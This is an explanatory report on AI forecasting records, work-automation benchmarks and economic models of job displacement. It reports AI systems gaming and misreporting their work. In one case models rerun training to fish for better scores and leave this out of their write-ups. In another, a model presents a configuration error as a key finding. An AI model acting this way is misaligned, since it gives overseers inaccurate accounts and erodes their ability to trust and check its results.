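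The forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They were least accurate on revenue. An outdated starting figure explains part of that error, but Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct figure, threefold growth in a year, the fastest that many of them assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

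People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. One year's results therefore give little indication of whose date for HLMI to trust. Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Someone may expect AI to pass every test on schedule but think that the tests leave out most of what a job requires. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil differ in this way, so a year of high benchmark scores doesn't settle their disagreement.

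### The expert panel's misses

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has made larger errors, all of them underestimates of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 round in which members forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the round closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years ahead of the forecast.

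This miss is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four leading models before GPT-5.2 had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones. An expert who knew this might still have thought a score of 33% was unlikely within weeks, but not that it was five years away.

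The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon went wrong even faster. In the round that opened on 20 April 2026, members forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the progress expected by the end of the year had appeared in under three weeks, though Mythos had been in development for longer.

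The same experts gave a median forecast of 2030 for when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, and superforecasters gave 2028. Naam's estimate of the horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Even if the true figure was only a third of that, AI had passed eight hours within months of the forecast.

These misses fit the institute's earlier finding that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. The misses are a reason to move the panel's near-term forecasts earlier, but a weaker reason to move its AGI date, which also depends on whether AI can do the many kinds of work that no benchmark covers.

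### How *AI 2027* has held up

Unlike most forecasts of very fast progress, the scenario *AI 2027* contains many figures that anyone can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the figures for 2025 with events and concluded in February that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In a preliminary update in July, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

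Although the authors were grading their own work, they chose a method that gave lower figures than the alternatives. They averaged over categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% in February, and using the median prediction would have given 84%.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified was among the slowest relative to the forecast. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of June, but its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the 2025 forecasting model that matched the scenario's timing, but at only 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

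In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those months by the actual pace of progress gives adjusted dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period runs from late 2027 to mid-2029, the range that Lifland and Kokotajlo report. At 75%, it runs from August 2027 to the end of 2028. They expected somewhat later dates than this calculation gives, because growth in computing power and staff would probably slow. A delay of about a year is a small error for such an extreme forecast, especially since the scenario was faster than most of the team's own medians.

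In the autumn they erred in the other direction. In February, AI's effect on the speed of AI research was one of the measures behind the scenario's schedule. By November, the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report was five months ahead of schedule, and under their own August model, it had less than a 4% chance. Even well-calibrated forecasters should occasionally see a 4% event happen, but the rest of the model depends on this quantity, so the miss is a reason to doubt precise dates from it, including the new ones.

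### Forecasts about jobs

In the best-known forecast of automation, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from O*NET scores for traits such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. "High risk" meant a probability above 70%.

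Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs could feasibly be automated, and they explicitly did not predict how many employers would automate. Many people still took the estimate to mean that almost half of jobs would disappear. That forecast would have been badly wrong so far, since the US had roughly 20 million more jobs a decade later. But total employment is a poor test of automation, because people who lose work in one occupation can find it in another.

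Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate of which jobs could be automated can't be scored until its two decades end in 2033, but their ranking of office jobs already looks doubtful. They gave accountants a 94% probability of being automatable, and software developers and writers only about 4%. Language models have since made some of their fastest progress in writing code and prose. Frey and Osborne had treated originality as a barrier to automation, which was a reasonable assumption at the time.

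Official forecasters have a longer record because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly publishes outlooks for occupations. In 2025, the economist Maxim Massenkoff examined how well these outlooks had predicted which occupations would decline. They generally got the direction right but added little to a simple extrapolation of each occupation's past growth. Extrapolation works well in ordinary times because a shrinking occupation usually keeps shrinking. It would fail if AI suddenly made a growing occupation shrink, which is the relevant case for most office jobs.

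Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated what customers would pay for AI in 2025 by almost half. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem: the median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Epoch AI notes that some of those with the highest forecasts had expected AI's effects on the job market to alarm the public. Spending on AI grew faster than respondents expected, without the visible job losses that some of them thought would follow.

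Judging by this record, a panel's prediction that AI will pass a particular test of desk work by 2030 is probably too late. Forecasts of HLMI or AGI can't be corrected in the same way, because the only ones whose dates have passed are those that were too early. Forecasters have also shown little ability to predict breaks from past trends in job losses, so even an accurate date for when AI could do a job is weak evidence of when people will stop being paid to do it.

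## How much of a non-physical job can AI do now?

AI can do many of the separate tasks in a non-physical job, but it usually fails to reach a professional standard when researchers give it whole pieces of real paid work. Scores vary widely between tests. Experts rated work by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at least as good as a professional's on 71% of the tasks in one test and on 2.5% of the projects in another. These results differ mostly because the tests use different kinds of work, and neither test covers a whole job.

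### The Remote Labor Index

The lower score comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 freelance projects, most of which professionals had already completed through the website Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The professionals reported more than 6,000 hours of work in total, worth about $144,000. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours and half cost less than $200.

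The AI receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Trained evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues asked for an overall judgment because work could satisfy every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional, especially in design. They report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. But two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence that the judgments are reliable.

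At the launch in October 2025, the best AI automated 2.5% of the projects (six of 240). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports updated results from July 2026 of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave a figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Fable 5 had attempted only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. Counting the other 22 as failures would have given 14.6%. The current 15.8% matches 38 successes in 240, so the evaluators have probably run the missing projects since.

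The rise is due partly to better models and partly to changes in how they were tested. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that in the earliest evaluations, the AIs had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first AI revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 for each project, compared with $50 for the other two models, because it costs more to run and would otherwise have hit the limit too often.

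The full budget of $150 per project is well below the average freelancer's price, but most attempts fail. A client who spent $150 on every project would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, not counting the time spent checking the results. The true cost is lower because many projects don't use the whole budget. Still, in July, trying AI first was not obviously cheaper than going straight to a freelancer.

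The rate may well be higher by now. The Center for AI Safety considers operating a computer the agents' weakest skill, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests that skill, up from 65.7% for the company's previous model.

The test's results don't measure the share of remote work that AI can do, because the projects come from only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with people, which probably made the test easier for AI. They also left out back-end programming because evaluators couldn't inspect it in a web browser. This probably made the test harder, since AI is good at code.

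### AI judges overrate AI work

Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The center adjusted the judge until it accepted about 3% of projects by four earlier AIs, the same rate as the human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

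One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how the judge can make mistakes. The brief called for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it used an image generator to make it, and its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and look around it. An AI that works badly in such a program will also be bad at inspecting models in it.

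An employer who wanted AI to both do the work and check it would have the same problem. The July results suggest that an AI critic improves the work, but someone still has to decide whether it is good enough to send to a client.

### Why some tests give much higher scores

GDPval, the test on which GPT-5.2 scored 71%, covers more ordinary office work. OpenAI's researchers started with the nine industries that contribute most to US output, picked 44 occupations that involve a lot of digital work, and had experienced professionals write 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a client from a price list. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, give the top score as 74%, by GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger version of the model. It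 won 60% of the comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%.

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks that investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers devised. For example, the AI might have to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. It gets a folder that contains the relevant documents and files about an unrelated client. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts. The top score in February was 30%, by Opus 4.6.

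| Test | Type of work | Average time for a person | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, in 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models | 29 hours | 4% |

Companies have released several generations of models since February, so these scores are better for comparing the tests than for judging what AI can do in December.

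Task length doesn't explain the differences in scores, since the test with the shortest tasks has the middle score. Brand and Burnham thought long projects were one reason for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. But in July, the Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. The models still couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they took only minutes to finish some art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours. The time horizon is therefore a poor guide to this kind of remote work, because it is based on longer tasks being harder.

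A better explanation is that the two tests require different kinds of output. GDPval mostly requires text and office documents, which language models handle well. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues needed results that evaluators could look at or listen to, so they favoured projects that produce images, video, sound and 3D models. An AI often has to use graphical software to make these, and sometimes the software is a weaker substitute for what a professional would use. For example, Photoshop doesn't run on the test's Linux computers.

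The tasks in APEX-Agents also mostly require text, but their writers revised them to be harder for AI. The AI has to search through irrelevant files and manage 79 software tools. Brand and Burnham suspect that a simpler set of tools would raise the scores.

Most office workers' tasks are more like GDPval's than like designing a ring. For them, the most relevant finding is that by early 2026 AI could match professionals at typical desk tasks if someone had already written clear instructions and collected the necessary information.

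AI does much worse on specialist work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in November on 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, though safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some tasks. Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval's designers did, because much ordinary work isn't worth the price of the best models. Their choice of fields is reasonable for tracking the best models, but it makes GDPx a poor sample of office jobs.

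### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested AI models on the organisation's own work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the test, which Epoch published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

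In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI graded AI models' work by the criteria it would use for an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back any of these results if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that AI could take over 65% of the work. The criteria the models met may also have been the easy ones, so AI isn't necessarily two thirds of the way to automating the tasks.

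The models' clearest success was drawing basic charts. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one at the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch AI removed the task from its test and now partly automates it in its daily work. A basic chart is well defined, and a colleague can see almost immediately whether it is right. But when the same model had to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, it crammed in too much information, even though it had many examples to follow. Epoch AI's human designer produced a clean, simple chart.

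GPT-6 Astra failed in a more worrying way when it had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output length limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have suspected the limit, raised it and started again. GPT-6 Astra instead presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. This was a failure of judgment, which is harder than running the code, and a manager who read only the conclusions might have missed the error.

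Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps the test difficult, but it makes the average understate how much of the staff's work AI can do. The sample is also small, and research probably requires more judgment than most office work.

AI is improving at these tasks, but not yet enough to meet the standard for an employee. In an earlier experiment, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his own job to AI, and it failed every task. In the November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models. None of them met that standard, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

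### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents completed real tasks delegated by its researchers. In October, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

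The 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. People tend not to delegate work they expect AI to do badly, so the rate for all research tasks of this length could be lower. But the rise since March may understate the improvement, because researchers who trust the agents more will also give them harder work. A 46% success rate is still too low to leave an agent unsupervised for a few hours.

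The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which is more than most employers pay an office worker for a day's work. That may be worthwhile for an AI company but not for an insurance company, though the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly.

A whole research project is much harder than a delegated task. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours each on AI chips and told them to invent a training method. The target was the improvement human researchers had achieved in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved none of that improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of it, after an adjustment for slower training, and did so largely by copying existing methods.

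Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, so that chance alone would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate. They had to check every result themselves, which reduces the benefit of delegating the research.

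Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the paper and still failed to match it. They therefore had difficulty carrying out an idea that someone else had already shown to work, not just coming up with one.

### What the tests leave out

In nearly all of these tests, someone else has decided what needs doing before the AI starts. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply all the necessary information and very little else. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, but the AI knows that everything it needs is in the folder. An accountant preparing a client's yearly accounts has to notice that a loan agreement is missing, work out who has it and ask for it. The accountant also knows things that nobody wrote down, such as which of the client's explanations turned out to be wrong last year. Epoch AI's test comes closest to these conditions because the models had to find their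 way around a workspace. They did worst on the tasks with the least precise instructions.

The tests also leave out most contact with other people. The AI gets one set of instructions and returns one set of files, so it can't ask the client which of two designs they prefer or persuade a colleague to send some figures early. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but he defines AGI as matching most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He notes that this excludes interacting with people and that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. Some of the other work is physical, but a lot of it is meetings, calls and negotiation, which non-physical jobs also involve.

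Employees also remain responsible for their work after they hand it in. Mazeika and colleagues excluded search-engine optimisation, which means getting a website to appear higher in search results, because evaluators would have had to wait to see whether it had succeeded. That was sensible for a test that many models must take, but the results of much professional work also take time to appear. A lawyer may learn only years later that a contract was badly drafted, and a project manager has to notice in March that a decision from January was a mistake. None of the tests in this section lasts long enough to show whether AI can handle this continuing responsibility.

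The tests also don't measure learning on the job. A new designer who submits a cluttered graphic gets comments and may avoid the same mistake next time. The models Epoch AI tested had one attempt and no comments, so their scores can't show whether they would have improved over a few months. Employers care a great deal about this because most new employees can't do the whole job in their first week either.

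The tests also leave out the help AI gets in ordinary use, where a person can answer its questions, correct a misunderstanding after ten minutes and ask for a second version. The result is often acceptable even when the first attempt wasn't. The tests therefore probably understate how capable AI is as a tool for an employee, while overstating how well it could replace one.

### Why a high score wouldn't show that a job can be automated

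Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI can automate a whole profession. The tasks in all three are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score would show that AI can do work that somebody has already specified. They expect that people in other professions would then spend less of their time on such work and more on planning, delegating and checking, as programmers have since they started using coding agents.

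They compare the three tests to SWE-bench Verified, on which the best AI had reached 80.9% by the end of 2025. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix software faults that somebody has described, which is only a narrow part of a programmer's job. In October 2026, with much better models, OpenAI's agents still completed only a quarter of the tasks that OpenAI's staff gave them in writing code to run models. The two kinds of programming are different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but Brand and Burnham's argument predicts this sort of gap.

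Brand and Burnham's argument is about what the tests can prove, and it is no reason to think that planning and checking will always need a person. AI companies can try to train models to do those parts of a job too. Brand and Burnham want tests of more complete work in messy, real workplaces. An employer could go further and give an AI one employee's entire workload for six months, including the emails and meetings, and count how often a person had to step in.

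## Does a job disappear when AI can do most of its tasks?

An occupation can keep all its workers, or even need more of them, after AI takes over nine tenths of the work, but not once AI does all of it. Economists have several explanations for why jobs survive partial automation, and radiology is the usual example. These explanations all rely on some task that AI can't do, so they are less reassuring if AI keeps learning new tasks.

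### Nine tenths of the work, or all of it

Suppose that AI takes over nine tenths of the hours in tax accountancy and costs nothing to run, and that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to clients. The price falls to a tenth, and each piece of advice needs a tenth of the human hours. But clients may buy more advice when it is cheaper. How much more depends on e, the price elasticity of demand. At a tenth of the price, clients buy 10^e times as much, so the hours of human work, as a multiple of today's, are

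0.1 × 10^e

If e is 0.5, clients buy about 3.2 times as much advice, and human hours fall by 68%. If e is 1, they buy ten times as much, and human hours stay the same. If e is 1.5, they buy 32 times as much, and human hours more than triple.

For any share s of the work below 100%, the formula becomes (1 − s)^(1 − e). The table shows the hours of human work, with today's hours set to 100.

| Share of the work AI does | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
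|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 100 | 141 |
| 90% | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, human work grows faster and faster as AI's share of the job approaches 100%, then falls to zero at 100%. At that point, clients could buy a thousand times as much tax advice without any firm employing an accountant.

The assumptions favor workers. If running the AI costs a tenth of the old price, the price falls only to a fifth of its old level. Human hours then halve at e = 1, and e has to be about 1.43 to keep them level. If firms keep the whole saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and human hours fall by 90%.

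The elasticity is also unlikely to stay the same if the price falls tenfold. *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* gives the example of Henry Ford's assembly line, which from 1913 greatly reduced the labour needed per car without causing employment in the industry to collapse. Few people owned a car then, so there were many potential new customers. Companies may likewise want much more software if it becomes cheaper, but most households need only one tax return a year, however cheap it is. Few office services have become ten times cheaper, so there is little evidence on what the elasticity would be for most non-physical jobs.

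### The O-ring argument

The calculation above treats the remaining human hours as ordinary ones, but automation can make them more valuable. The economist Michael Kremer described the reason in 1993 in a theory that he named after the faulty O-ring seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, if every step has to go well for the product to be worth anything, the effects of skill multiply instead of adding up. The Scaffold's *The work that remains* gives the formula:

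Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Y is the value of the output, and each q is the quality of one task.

Suppose a financial report takes ten steps and a person gets each one right 95% of the time. The whole report is then right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If AI does nine of the steps perfectly, this rises to 95%, because only the human step can go wrong. Improving the person's accuracy on that step from 95% to 99% now saves four reports in every hundred, compared with about 2.5 before, so a careful worker is worth more than before.

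The same formula can give employers a reason not to automate. If AI does nine of the ten steps and gets each one right only 90% of the time, 61% of the reports will be wrong even if a human does the tenth step perfectly. An employer might do better to keep people on all ten steps, even if the AI is free.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who loses some tasks has more time for the others. In a simple example, a worker does two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it, and output is the two qualities multiplied together. A worker who splits the day evenly produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine with a quality of 0.6 takes over one task, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and output rises to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the machine takes over both, output drops to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because the machine does the second task better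 than a worker who splits the day but worse than one who spends the whole day on it.

So nobody can predict job losses by checking tasks one at a time. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. They also find that employers may have to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve smoothly. A job could therefore look safe for years and then change abruptly.

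Accountants have fit the argument so far. A decade after Frey and Osborne rated the job highly automatable, the US had 1.6 million accountants and auditors, according to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, and official forecasters expected that number to grow 5% by 2034. They expected the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, who mostly record and reconcile transactions, to fall 6%.

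The O-ring formula is too strict for a lot of office work, though, since one dull slide doesn't make a whole presentation worthless. The benefit of concentrating on one task is also limited, because an accountant with ten times as long to sign an audit may not do a better job.

### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones and his co-authors make a related argument about quantities instead of quality. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe total output by

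Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines complete, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task that machines perform in unlimited amounts adds nothing to the sum. If every task but one is unlimited, total output equals the output of that one task. Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit output in this way weak links.

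The paper sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Suppose output depends on ten equally important tasks and AI can do an unlimited amount of nine of them. Output rises only 2.7-fold if the people on the tenth task produce the same amount as before, but 27-fold if everyone who worked on the other nine moves to the tenth and is equally good at it. The tenth task therefore limits the gain without making it small, and people earn nearly all the income because their task is the only scarce one.

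Computers show a similar pattern. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because their price fell faster than their use grew. The choice of 0.3 for σ is less certain. It is based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit on σ, and some of those estimates are 0.5 or more. With σ at 0.5, the 2.7-fold gain in the example becomes tenfold.

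The argument suggests that human labour overall will still be needed, but not that any particular occupation will survive. Jones and Tonetti mention lift operators, typists and travel agents, whose work machines mostly took over while other tasks stayed scarce. If AI learned all of accountancy, the remaining weak links might be in nursing or plumbing, and accountants would have to move into those jobs.

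The formula doesn't show how long the weak links will last. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only because machines take over the last human tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come earlier than these scenarios allow. Both scenarios base their pace on past automation, so they are poor evidence against a forecast that AI will automate tasks faster than past technologies did.

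### Expert tasks and routine tasks

When machines take over some of a job's tasks, the number of workers and their pay can move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that both depend on whether machines take the most or least skilled part of the job.

Computers took over routine tasks from two kinds of clerk. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the work that requires training. Fewer people qualified for the job, so pay rose. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and were left with counting and stocking. More people could then do the job, and pay fell.

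| US workers | Number, 1980 | Number, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They measured expertise by the vocabulary of the descriptions, assuming that skilled tasks are described with rare words specific to one field. Occupations whose remaining tasks required more expertise tended to gain pay and lose workers relative to the average, and those whose tasks required less tended to do the reverse. Losing tasks also reduced employment, regardless of how much expertise the lost tasks required.

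Their model assumes that e is above 1 and that workers in the occupation must still do whatever machines can't. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have declined because customers had enough bookkeeping, which would mean that e in the earlier formula was below 1.

The theory predicts that AI will affect different non-physical jobs differently. An AI that is good at well-specified work but poor at judgment, like the ones in recent tests, would leave lawyers or analysts with the difficult decisions. Fewer lawyers and analysts would be employed, and they would earn more. An AI that is good at the analysis itself might leave someone to collect the facts and explain the answer to a client. Far more people can do that, so the occupation could grow while its pay fell, leaving lawyers who had spent ten years learning to do the analysis worse off. Autor and Thompson (2026)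 point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that this second kind of automation tends to lower wages even though it raises productivity.

### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said "people should stop training radiologists now". According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, he expected AI to do the job better within five to ten years. Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis.

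The forecast was fairly good about image analysis. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, released in 2017, as more accurate at detecting pneumonia than a panel of certified radiologists. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes AI as matching or exceeding radiologists' performance.

The advice to stop training radiologists was bad. The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Fortune, and hospitals still can't find enough of them. In 2025, US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places. Average pay was $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Official forecasters expect employment of radiologists to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

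AI took over less of the work than Hinton's remark suggested. Most radiology models detect one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them and know which one to use for each question. Diagnosis also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest goes to supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking whether a scan is the right one to order. Regulators and insurers also slowed adoption. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (West, 2025) adds that the law forbids patients to use AI in place of a radiologist.

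Even perfect AI diagnosis would not have eliminated the profession. If AI had done diagnosis, a third of the work, for free and the price of scans had fallen by a third, human hours would have dropped by 18% with a demand elasticity of e = 0.5. Hours would have dropped by a third only if the lower price had not increased demand for scans.

The number of radiologists has grown alongside AI, but probably not because of it. There is little sign that the work became cheaper and so created its own demand. Pay rose, and The New Republic describes months-long backlogs at some imaging centres. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), a medical graduate about to start a radiology fellowship says that AI won't help radiologists read scans faster or solve the shortage. The radiologists who spoke to CNN mostly attribute the growth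 to an ageing population and wider use of scans.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suspects that economists are wrong to treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because he knows of no specific task at which radiologists beat AI, yet their numbers are growing. A simpler explanation, based on Mousa's account, is that for each task researchers have tested there may be a model that beats radiologists, but no single system that does all of a radiologist's daily work.

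Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. Their job looked more exposed to AI than most, so its survival should make people more confident about other jobs. That inference is sound for the image-classifying AI of the past decade, but much weaker for a general system that could read any scan, write the report, answer the surgeon's questions and review the next order. The two thirds of the job that protected radiologists is also mostly non-physical.

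### When AI can learn the remaining tasks

A worker can lose their job before AI matches them at their last remaining task. If the machine in the two-task example improves from 0.6 to 0.9, output is 0.9 when the worker does one of the tasks and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 when the machine does both. Without the worker, the employer loses a tenth of the output but saves a wage, so the employer comes out ahead unless that tenth is worth more than the wage.

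As the remaining human work becomes more valuable, AI companies also have a reason to automate it. If lawyers earn more because only they can judge a difficult case, a product that judges difficult cases can sell for more. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve with data. In its model, even when tasks complement each other, as in Jones and Tonetti's formula, automation keeps rising, and in the limit machines do all production.

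Firms can also rearrange the work so that they no longer need the human step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that a firm may give AI a step that people do better if AI already does the steps before and after it. For example, AI might extract the figures from a loan application and write the summary, while a person is better at handling odd entries in between. The person needs 10 minutes for those entries, plus 15 minutes to read the AI's work and hand the file back. If the AI handles the entries instead, its mistakes take an average of 20 minutes to fix. The firm therefore saves an average of five minutes by leaving the step to the AI, even though the person is better at it.

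Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in how AI is already used. AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. This fits their theory, but it may also be because neighbouring steps are similar kinds of work.

Other jobs are harder to split into separate tasks. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest. Silicon Continent gives the accountant as an example of a strong bundle, because the same person interprets the law for a particular client, signs the audit and bears the legal risk. Separating these tasks is costly if the person who signs has to repeat the analysis first. But this, too, is only a barrier to partial automation. If an AI does the whole job, the tasks don't have to be separated, though the law may still require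 a person to sign.

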